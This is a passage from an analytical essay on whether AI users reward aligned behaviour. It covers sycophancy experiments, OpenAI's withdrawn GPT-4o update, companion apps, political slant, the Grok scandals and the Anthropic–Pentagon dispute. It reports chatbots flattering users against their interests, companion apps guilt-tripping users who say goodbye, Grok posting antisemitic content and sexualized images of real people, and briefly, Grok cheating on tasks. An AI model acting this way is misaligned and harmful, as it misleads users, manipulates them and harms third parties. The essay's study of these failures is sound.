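Zou attributes the gap more to ignorance than to indifference, since about 60% of users didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who did know used 0.34 more privacy tools, such as temporary chats or deleting their history, than otherwise similar people who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with using only 0.17 more tools.

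The comparison makes concern look weaker than it was. A four-point move from the bottom of that scale to the top is associated with about 0.67 more tools, twice the difference associated with knowing the policy. Causation could also run the other way, because people who care enough to protect their conversations are more likely to look up the policy. Ignorance is probably part of the explanation, but telling everyone the policy might change behaviour less than Zou expects.

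PRISM-X found a gap between stated preference and attention, even within a single sitting. Participants bid most for the model they rated highest 72% of the time. But their stated favourite was the model they had spoken to first, or written to most, in only 30% to 39% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among four. Attention is an imperfect measure of preference, since people may write more to a model that keeps getting things wrong. In more demanding tests, people choose between chatbots with something real at stake.

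## What people choose once they have used a product: agreement, honesty and attachment

When surveyed about what makes a good AI model, people ask for truthfulness more than anything else. But an assistant can also please them with what researchers call sycophancy: praising their work, agreeing with their opinions and taking their side in a quarrel, even at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sycophancy is a good test of whether users reward the behaviour they ask for, because flattery is pleasant immediately and any harm comes later.

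Sycophancy also separates the two kinds of value alignment. In its published guidelines, OpenAI tells its models not to be sycophantic, so a version of ChatGPT that flattered people would go against the company's stated values while giving many users something they enjoy.

### Flattery compared with criticism

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side, and the rest talked to a version instructed to disapprove.

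People who got the flattering version rated its answers 9% higher for quality and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher, about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. They also trusted it 8% more as a capable adviser and 9% more as a moral one. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply, and the differences were in the same direction.

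People who were flattered in the live chats also judged themselves about one point more in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after flattering advice. Sycophancy may also harm the user, but much of the harm falls on that other person, who has no say in which chatbot the user picks.

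Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar preference in politics. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, participants preferred chatbots that validated their views to ones that challenged them. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that people enjoyed the conversations because of the validation. Participants also tended to see the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as biased. In the quarrel experiments, people called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one.

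So someone who sincerely wants honesty can ask for it, get agreement instead, and believe the request worked. Some users do notice. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who decided its feedback was meaningless because it would validate any position, and who lost confidence in work it had praised. Others knew about the flattery and valued it, in some cases as a kind of therapy.

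The quarrel experiments, however, compared a fairly normal assistant with an unusually harsh one that few companies would try to sell. The flattering version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do. The critical version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to a preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval.

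Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had GPT-4o edit its own replies to remove validating language. In one of their studies, 500 people discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, for three exchanges each. They then chose which one they would most like to continue with, and 54.6% chose the flattering chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance.

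The people who chose the most flattering chatbot mostly said that it understood them best or was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice the most objective. About 45% of people preferred one of the less flattering chatbots, so there may be a sizeable market for candid chatbots, even for conversations about personal problems.

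### More flattery than usual

An AI company deciding whether to make its product more sycophantic starts with an ordinary assistant, not one that condemns its customers. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested what happens when an ordinary assistant flatters people more. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included estimating a tax bill, investing money, and choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger.

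Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking with a chatbot for about three minutes. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. The share was 77% for a second version, which had one more instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

The extra flattery made the chatbot slightly less popular. It lowered ratings by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on a five-point scale. After each conversation, participants also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. On average, they chose the same chatbot 65% of the time, and the extra flattery lowered this by 1.5 percentage points.

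To give that last question real consequences, Conlon and Schwardmann told participants that they would carry out one of the choices for a randomly selected 1% of people. A selected person who had asked for the same chatbot would have a later conversation with the same model and instructions, while for someone who had asked for a different one, both would change. Nobody could tell in advance which answer would count, so it made sense to answer honestly every time. This is better evidence than asking people what they might do, although the stakes were low because only about 15 people were affected and each stood to gain only a better three-minute chat.

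The fall of 1.5 points was also statistically weak (*p* between 0.05 and 0.10), with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 3.1 points to a rise of 0.1. This makes it very unlikely that people wanted more flattery in these tasks, though it isn't firm evidence that they dislike it. Model quality had a much clearer effect. People were more than five points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o.

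In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. Participants gave the ordinary version 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction and the accuracy-first version 3.76. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful, even though it was instructed to remain respectful. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the ordinary one.

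In a separate automated test, a user kept pressing the model to accept wrong answers. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%. The raters never saw these mistakes, because they were discussing matters of opinion. They may have disliked the disagreement or its tone, but they did not knowingly choose a less accurate product. With only about 50 people for each version, the study could have missed a small preference for extra flattery.

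### Why the results differ

The experiments look less contradictory when arranged by what each one compared.

| Study | Subject | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Which people favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | The user's own quarrel | Disapproves of the user | About as agreeable as commercial assistants | More agreeable |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal problems | Neutral or challenging | Affirms the user | More agreeable |
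| Naveed and Fain | Policy questions | Puts accuracy first | Ordinary assistant | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy questions | Ordinary assistant | Sycophantic | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic decisions | Ordinary assistant | Builds confidence in the user's leaning | Less agreeable, slightly |

The starting level of flattery seems to explain most of the pattern. People prefer an assistant of roughly the usual agreeableness to a colder or harsher one, but they gain little from an even more agreeable one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbots with 54 other models by sending them all the same opening messages. All 54 were less sycophantic than the more flattering version of their chatbot, and about two-thirds were less sycophantic than the ordinary version. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users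 like best.

Whether the researchers measured preference through ratings or through choices with consequences explains less of the difference in results. In the economic decisions, ratings and choices both moved slightly against flattery. In the conversations about personal problems, people who had to choose still mostly picked the flattering chatbot.

How much flattery users want may depend heavily on the subject. Someone estimating a tax bill has a reason to want the right answer, and hearing that the first guess was too low is not much of an insult. Someone who has fallen out with a sister has more pride at stake. Participants in the economic experiment were more likely to ask for AI help with tasks that had a correct answer, and less likely to ask for it with moral ones, so people may look for different things in the two cases. None of these experiments compared an ordinary assistant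 with a more flattering one in a conversation about the user's own quarrel, where a preference for extra flattery would be easiest to find. It is therefore too early to conclude that users don't want more flattery than ordinary assistants already give.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI explained the mistake on 2 May in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

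OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It concluded that this new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users can press thumbs-up within seconds of reading advice, long before they learn whether it was any good.

Before the release, OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version while others kept the old one. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the new version because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI said the model was flattering people and also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

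The New York Times reported in November 2025, citing employees, that users in the A/B test were also more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. If so, this is the best evidence that people want more flattery than they already get, since the update was more flattering than usual and still did well on a measure of real use. But OpenAI had changed other things at the same time, including how the model used memory and recent information, and any of these changes might have brought people back.

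The withdrawal doesn't show that customers rejected the flattery either. Many people mocked it online, but OpenAI published no figures on cancellations, and three days is too short to learn much from them. OpenAI was responding to criticism and to its own safety concerns. The episode is better evidence of how companies behave, and of the danger of training on quick ratings, than of what users would have paid for.

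### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to its earlier, less flattering version, and many people grew fond of it. In early August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than half as often as GPT-4o, so it was closer to the company's stated values. Thousands of people protested within hours, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers.

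*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts published on X over nine days with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and one user called it a "safe haven". In about 13%, users said they depended on it for work or other practical tasks. Some of these users had spent a long time learning its quirks and building routines around them, and one who ran a creative business described the sudden loss as a huge blow. Some posts expressed both attachment and dependence, but most expressed neither.

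Users also complained that GPT-5 was less creative and unpleasant to deal with. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one wrote. Others objected mainly to having no choice, especially if they were paying. Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private disappointment into a collective protest about users' rights. However, posts collected during a protest can't prove what caused it.

Very few of these people said that they missed being told they were right, though perhaps nobody would put it that way. GPT-4o combined warmth, familiarity and agreement, so we can't tell from the campaign which of them people wanted back. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer a week or so later and said that its tests found no increase in sycophancy, which suggests that a company can make a model warmer without making it more sycophantic. Doing so may be difficult, though. Ibrahim and two co-authors reported in Nature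 in 2026 that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, at a time when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. A better indication of how many people would act on their attachment came in January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Most users were not paying and so couldn't choose GPT-4o. If one in twenty had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Given ChatGPT's size, that is still several hundred thousand paying customers who deliberately selected an old model.

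Public anger also faded. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) studied 668,000 Reddit posts about AI models and found that opinion of OpenAI recovered around the release of GPT-5.1, after the backlash against GPT-5. Complaints do not necessarily mean lost customers. Between late 2022 and late 2025, the negative share of posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% to 46%, while ChatGPT grew from almost nothing to hundreds of millions of weekly users. Anthropic was the only one of the three most-discussed companies whose reputation on Reddit improved, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues link its successful releases to the coding tool Claude Code, not to its values.

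### Companion apps

Companion apps sell the relationship itself, which makes attachment easier to see. Replika is a chatbot that many users treat as a friend or partner. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic role play, around the time Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. Lai reviews research that describes users as distraught, with some experiencing the change as the death of their companion. In March, Luka restored the old version for people who had joined before February.

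Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied the same episode in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Users felt that their companion had lost its identity, and those who felt this more strongly tended to mourn the old version and value the new one less. In further research, users of a companion app reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

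This kind of attachment makes switching harder, but users may be loyal to a particular character rather than to the company behind it. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services. A company that changes a model's behaviour to match the company's stated values can therefore lose the users most attached to the model, even if new users would like the change.

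For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 real farewells on six popular companion apps and found that roughly four in ten received a manipulative reply. In some replies, the companion tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving. In others, it offered a reason to stay, such as a photo it had just taken. One app, Flourish, did none of this, so companion apps don't have to use these tactics.

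In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, manipulative farewells increased people's activity in the chat by up to 14 times after they said goodbye. They stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, especially when the messages were needy or controlling.

A company that counted only messages would consider the manipulation a success. But people only said they intended to leave, and some who plan to abandon an app are still using it a month later. Companies may find curiosity more tempting than guilt as a tactic, because it holds people's attention and annoys them less.

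### Ratings, habits and staying

Quick ratings seem to be a poor guide to lasting demand when a product can please people without helping them. Return visits are a better guide, but they can also mislead because people may come back out of habit or loneliness.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that people can quickly get into the habit of turning to AI for emotional support. In two experiments, people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then talked for five minutes with a randomly assigned partner. They rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had asked for the AI, but talking to the AI made them more willing to choose it next time whether or not they had wanted it. In a 28-day study of 981 people, conducted with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted preferences toward AI and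 away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

This is better evidence that use creates preference than the survey finding that Claude's users trust Claude, because people were randomly assigned to talk to the AI. But it concerns AI in general rather than one brand against another. The habit would probably help whichever assistant someone already uses, which for most people is ChatGPT.

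The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to testing whether flattery keeps people using a chatbot. Participants held twelve conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot. Those with the flattering one felt better understood, and this feeling grew during the study. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. But they were a little less satisfied with their social lives than people who had the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

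About 84% of people with a chatbot completed all twelve conversations, with no detectable difference between the three styles. If flattery strongly encouraged people to keep using a chatbot, more of them might have dropped out of the other two groups. But a $10 bonus for finishing gave participants a good reason to continue with a chatbot they didn't much like.

Ordinary customers get no such bonus, and small differences in how long they stay are worth a lot of money. Suppose an app charges $10 a month and loses 5% of its subscribers each month. The average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $200. If manipulative farewells raised the monthly loss to 6%, the average stay would fall to just under 17 months and the income to about $167. On a flat subscription, the extra messages would bring in no revenue to offset that loss, though an app that sold advertising might still earn more overall.

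None of these experiments could reliably have detected a difference that small. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% monthly loss of users from a 6% loss, a company would need to follow about 8,000 people in each group for a month, or longer if the irritation built up slowly. The makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude easily have enough users to do this. They could randomly give some users a more candid assistant and count who was still subscribing six months later, but none of them seems to have published such a test.

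## Products whose values attract some buyers and repel others

On questions like the death penalty, a product that matches one buyer's values will conflict with another's. Some users will find an answer fair and others will call the same answer propaganda, so buyers will disagree about which product is "aligned". Flattery, by contrast, can please everyone, because an assistant can praise each user for something different.

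Values that repel some buyers can still be good for business. Suppose a third of users want a right-leaning assistant, the rest want a left-leaning one, and nobody cares about anything else. If four of the five assistants on sale lean left, they get about 17% of the market each, while the one that leans right gets 33%. A company can gain from a position that most people dislike if its rivals are competing with each other for everyone else. But this only works if buyers notice the slant and care about it enough to choose by it.

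### How Americans see the slant

In 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford had 10,007 Americans judge the political slant of 24 AI models from eight companies. The researchers asked the models 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship. Participants then compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, making 180,126 assessments, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

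Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats also saw one in models from seven of the eight companies. OpenAI's models seemed furthest left, with a perceived slant four times that of Google's, which seemed the most neutral. xAI's models seemed second furthest left, although the company's founder, Elon Musk, promotes its chatbot Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Grok came out furthest left when he and his colleagues repeated the exercise with models available in late summer 2025.

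These ratings measure perception. Most of the questions depend on people's values, so there is no correct answer to compare the models' answers with. People may also see bias in a plain statement of fact.

The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and people found them less slanted and higher in quality. Republicans said they would be modestly more interested in using the models.

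In the later round, Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that people considered unslanted. Hall concludes that Americans don't want a political echo chamber. This may not conflict with the experiments in which people preferred chatbots that validated their politics, since they also tended to see those chatbots as unbiased. People may call an answer neutral because they like it. The neutral instruction is better evidence because the researchers changed the answers themselves. However, participants only said what they might use and didn't have to give up another assistant.

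### Whether slant changes what people use

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave 293 American adults a choice between two chatbots for checking news headlines. Both ran on GPT-5.1, but one searched left-leaning news outlets and the other right-leaning ones, and each was instructed to reflect that side's principles. Participants saw only a list of example outlets for each, such as The Guardian or Fox News. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

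About 36% of participants were conservative, so between 30% and 39% of all users must have chosen the right-leaning chatbot. A company could do well with a third of the market. But participants had no neutral option, which the slant ratings suggest many would have liked, and the two chatbots did not differ in price or underlying model. People's choices were also more partisan than their reactions. In a companion experiment, 412 people used both chatbots, and their trust in a headline moved toward the chatbot's verdict whichever way the chatbot leaned.

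Real behaviour on X, Musk's social network, shows a similar split. Users can ask Grok or a rival assistant, Perplexity, to check a post by mentioning the assistant in a reply. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed 1.67 million such requests from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republican than Democratic, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Asking either took about the same effort, so price and convenience don't easily explain the difference.

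Grok's answers may not explain its partisan appeal either, given that people who didn't know the source rated them as left-leaning. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues also found that reactions to Grok's fact-checks divided along party lines when people knew Grok had written them, while reactions to Perplexity's did not. Much of Grok's partisan appeal therefore seems to come from its name and owner, which would make it a response to the company's conduct more than to the product's behaviour. However, the version of Grok that replies on X differs from the one sold to developers, so its answers may lean differently.

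This sorting hardly appears in people's choice of a main assistant. EMI Research Solutions, a market research firm, found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, whose maker had the most left-leaning models in the original ratings. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots. Democrats use AI more often at work, but Bloom and Makridis found in *The Politics of AI* that the gap disappears after controlling for education, industry and occupation.

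Most people probably ask an assistant about recipes and spreadsheets far more often than about abortion, so a political slant rarely affects them. ChatGPT may also lean less against its users than the ratings imply. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to give it details about fictional users, but not their politics. ChatGPT adjusted its answers to fit the views it inferred. A product that adapts like this can serve both sides, which leaves less room for a partisan rival. An essay in UnHerd adds that people have to believe the information they get is unbiased, so an assistant that openly promised to tell them what they wanted to hear would attract few users.

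### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok. In the following days, Grok praised Hitler on X and repeated a trope common among neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour, according to a U.S. Senate (2025) letter to Musk. It also called itself "MechaHitler" (Platformer, *Grok is on the rocks*, 2025).

Grok's daily revenue on iPhones and iPads rose from $99,000 on 8 July to $419,000 on 11 July, and daily downloads rose from 52,000 to 197,000, according to estimates by the app-data firm Appfigures in ProPakistani's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Hits Wild Revenue Spike* (2025). But xAI had released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, and the launch could have hidden a substantial loss of customers. If the posts put off a fifth of the people who would otherwise have paid, revenue on 11 July would have been about $524,000 without the posts.

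An earlier launch supports the idea that the new model drove the increase. Appfigures' *Grok Dethroned ChatGPT Last Week* (2025) estimates that when xAI made Grok 3 free in February 2025, the app passed a million App Store downloads within six days and beat ChatGPT on one of those days. A powerful free model was enough to cause a spike without a scandal. On 14 July xAI also added animated companions, including one designed for sexual conversation. Downloads rose 40% the next day but revenue rose only 9%, so the companions seem to have attracted more curious users than paying ones.

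Any backlash was too weak to stop Grok's growth over the summer. Its monthly mobile revenue, after app-store fees, rose from $2.6 million in June to $6.8 million in August. Appfigures' *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* (2025) credits the rise to new features and Musk's promotion. Ariel found in *X's Mobile Revenue Stays Put While Downloads Take a Tumble* that X earned $16.9 million in July, no less than in June. xAI was privately owned, so it had no public share price that could fall.

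All these figures are hard to interpret because people could get Grok through an X subscription or buy it separately. The X and Grok apps together earned $46 million before fees in December 2025, including $17 million from Grok, according to Appfigures' *X's Revenue Doubled When It Split Grok Into Its Own App*. Some of Grok's revenue growth probably came from money that customers would otherwise have paid to X.

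### Grok's sexualized images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimate in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. In January, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok for a few weeks, and British and European regulators opened investigations. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*), but both apps stayed.

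Grok's US market share grew faster during the backlash over sexualized images than before it. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) cites estimates from the data firm Apptopia that Grok's share rose from 1.9% in January 2025 to 14% in December and 17.8% in January 2026. It gained 3.8 points in that last month, compared with an average of 1.1 a month over the previous eleven. Kantrowitz (2026), also using Apptopia's data, found that downloads surged just as the news broke. Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* reports that Grok entered the App Store's ten most downloaded apps worldwide for the first time, with about 7 million downloads in January.

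Publicity could explain this growth, since many people must have heard of Grok for the first time. Some may also have wanted the feature that caused the outrage. If so, Grok gained customers through a feature that harmed women and children who had no part in the transaction, which is a severe external effect. The download figures don't show how many people came to make such images and how many were curious or wanted Grok for something else.

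Grok's monthly downloads fell from more than 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April, according to AppMagic data cited in Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead*. Kikar HaShabbat's *גרוק של מאסק בנפילה חופשית* suggests that new charges and limits were the cause. In March xAI put its image generator behind a $30-a-month subscription, and in April it tightened the limits on free use. Daily mobile users then fell from 13.9 million in March to 12.2 million in April. The timing fits the price increase better than it fits disgust, which should have had its largest effect in January, when the news was fresh. Rivals were also growing quickly that spring.

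Grok's popularity also varies widely depending on the measure. Ipsos (2026) asked Americans in March which AI services they had used in the past week. Pew Research Center asked in February which they ever used, and Recon Analytics asked 260,000 Americans which they paid for.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apptopia, in Kantrowitz and Fortune | January 2026 | Share of US chatbot app use | 15.2% | 45.3% |
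| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | US adults who ever use it | 8% | 44% |
| Ipsos | March 2026 | US adults who used it in the past week | 5% | 31% |
| Recon Analytics, in Republic World | April–June 2026 | Americans surveyed who pay for it | 0.174% | Over 6% |

Grok was a third of ChatGPT's size in the app data, which for ChatGPT come from Fortune (2026), and about a sixth according to Ipsos. It had less than a thirtieth as many paying customers, and the paying share had barely moved from 0.173% a year earlier. Grok had attracted a large audience, but evidently few Americans valued it enough to buy it, which suggests that it lacked a large group of committed customers who chose it for its values. It did no better with businesses, as only 7% of companies were actively using it, though its record of cheating on tasks may have deterred them as much as the scandal did.

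Some people may have left X rather than Grok. Threads, Meta's rival network, had 141.5 million daily mobile users on 7 January, compared with X's 125 million. 9to5Mac (2026) attributes most of that lead to a longer trend, though installs of Bluesky, another rival, also rose during the scandal.

### DeepSeek's rise and the bans

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Reporters quickly found that the app wouldn't discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and that the company stored users' data in China, but these findings didn't keep the app from the top of the charts.

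Price is the obvious rival explanation. DeepSeek gave R1 away while OpenAI charged at least $20 a month for o1, its comparable reasoning model. Novelty helped too, since a little-known Chinese company had nearly matched the best American models with far less money. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost about 17% of its market value on 27 January. Investors were reacting to the possibility that AI would need fewer chips, so the fall is not evidence of their views on censorship.

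DeepSeek's values were also easy for an American to miss. In the slant study, people rated its models as close to neutral on US politics, and someone who wanted help with algebra would never encounter the censorship. Those who did object could sometimes use the model without those values. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and in February Perplexity released a version it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors.

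Governments reacted more strongly than users. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data at the end of January. Taiwan and Australia barred the app from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. Most of these measures concerned data and security more than the model's answers. The restrictions also make usage a poor measure of preference, since people in South Korea who couldn't download the app weren't rejecting it.

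According to Ipsos, only 1% of American adults in March 2026 had used DeepSeek in the previous week. Distrust of China may have contributed, but DeepSeek also lost users in China, where censorship can't explain the loss because the law imposes similar censorship on every competitor. The Chinese data firm QuestMobile estimated that DeepSeek's monthly users there fell from about 194 million in March 2025 to 145 million in September, while ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, overtook it with 172 million. American companies had meanwhile started to offer their own free reasoning models, which removed much of DeepSeek's original advantage.

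### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, and it did so even in historical scenes. Conservatives in particular accused Google of forcing its politics on users. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from making images of people. It didn't begin restoring the feature until late August, starting with paying users.

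Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by more than 4% on Monday 26 February, wiping over $70 billion off its market value. News reports linked the fall to Gemini, but investors were already worried that Google was behind in AI and that chatbots would take business from its search engine. An embarrassing product failure would have strengthened those worries even among investors who didn't care about Gemini's politics. By 18 March the shares were above their price before the fall, helped by a report that Apple might build Gemini into iPhones. The prospect of wider distribution seems to have mattered to investors at least as much as the images had.

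The effect on use is hard to judge because Google had renamed its chatbot from Bard to Gemini only two weeks earlier, so there was no settled trend to compare with. Any damage was temporary, since Gemini's share of US chatbot app use rose from 14.7% in January 2025 to 25.2% a year later, according to Apptopia figures published in Fortune. By then, Americans were rating Google's models the most neutral.

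Cautious answers can also offend people. In the same month, a user asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that each person should decide for themselves. Free Systems uses this example to distinguish neutrality from truthfulness. People may like balanced answers about the death penalty and still expect a direct answer about Hitler.

### Assistants for a nation or a faith

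Some developers build for one group from the start. The French company Mistral launched mobile apps for its assistant, Le Chat, in February 2025, and President Emmanuel Macron urged people on television to download it instead of ChatGPT. It passed a million downloads in two weeks. Patriotism probably helped, but so did the free publicity and an unusually fast version. Downloads also don't show how many people kept using it.

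China's assistants have far larger audiences, but they don't compete with ChatGPT or Claude there, so Doubao's 172 million users can't show that Chinese people prefer an assistant with Chinese values. Language is also hard to separate from values. In August 2025, Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, launched an Arabic assistant and promoted it as reflecting Islamic culture. People who choose it may want those values or just better Arabic, and the company doesn't seem to have published usage figures that could help show which.

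Religious apps are a clearer case of people seeking out particular values, since general assistants can already answer questions about scripture. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that Bible Chat, a Christian app, had more than 30 million downloads. But someone can use Bible Chat to ask about a psalm and still use ChatGPT for a spreadsheet, so the app's success doesn't necessarily take users away from general assistants.

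## The Pentagon dispute of early 2026 as a test

In late February 2026, Anthropic refused the US military's terms for using Claude, the government retaliated, and OpenAI took its own Pentagon contract. Many people announced they were leaving ChatGPT for Claude. ChatGPT itself hadn't changed, so they were reacting to company conduct, and their response is weak evidence about whether product alignment sells. But the episode is the closest the AI market has come to a natural experiment on values, because the news broke suddenly and put two rivals in opposite positions.

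### From the refusal to the amended contract

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and until shortly before the dispute it was the only company of its kind approved for use on classified military systems. It would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access for "all lawful purposes" and threatened to end the contract and label the company a national security risk, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Dario Amodei refused. He argued partly that current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs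 a robotics center at George Mason University, also considers the models unreliable, but she blamed Anthropic's own hype for the government's wish to use them.

On Friday 27 February, when the Pentagon's deadline expired, President Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later Sam Altman, who had earlier supported Anthropic's position, announced that OpenAI would supply models for the Pentagon's classified network.

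Altman said that OpenAI's agreement contained the same limits Anthropic had wanted. Outlook Business' *‘Cancel ChatGPT' Movement* quotes OpenAI's further assurances that it kept full control of its safety systems and that its own security-cleared staff would stay involved. Customers who wanted to reward the more principled company therefore had to choose between two firms that claimed the same limits, and few could check how the Pentagon would use either firm's model.

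Calls to "Cancel ChatGPT" spread on Reddit and X over the weekend, some with instructions for moving to Claude. On Monday Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a small crowd chanting against surveillance and "a robot war" outside OpenAI's headquarters on Tuesday.

OpenAI then amended the contract, a change that Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’* attributes to the backlash. The new terms barred surveillance of Americans through personal data bought from companies. The limit on autonomous weapons still applied only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. Customer pressure may not fully explain the change, since Altman also had to answer to his employees and had called a company-wide meeting for that Tuesday.

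### Percentages from one weekend

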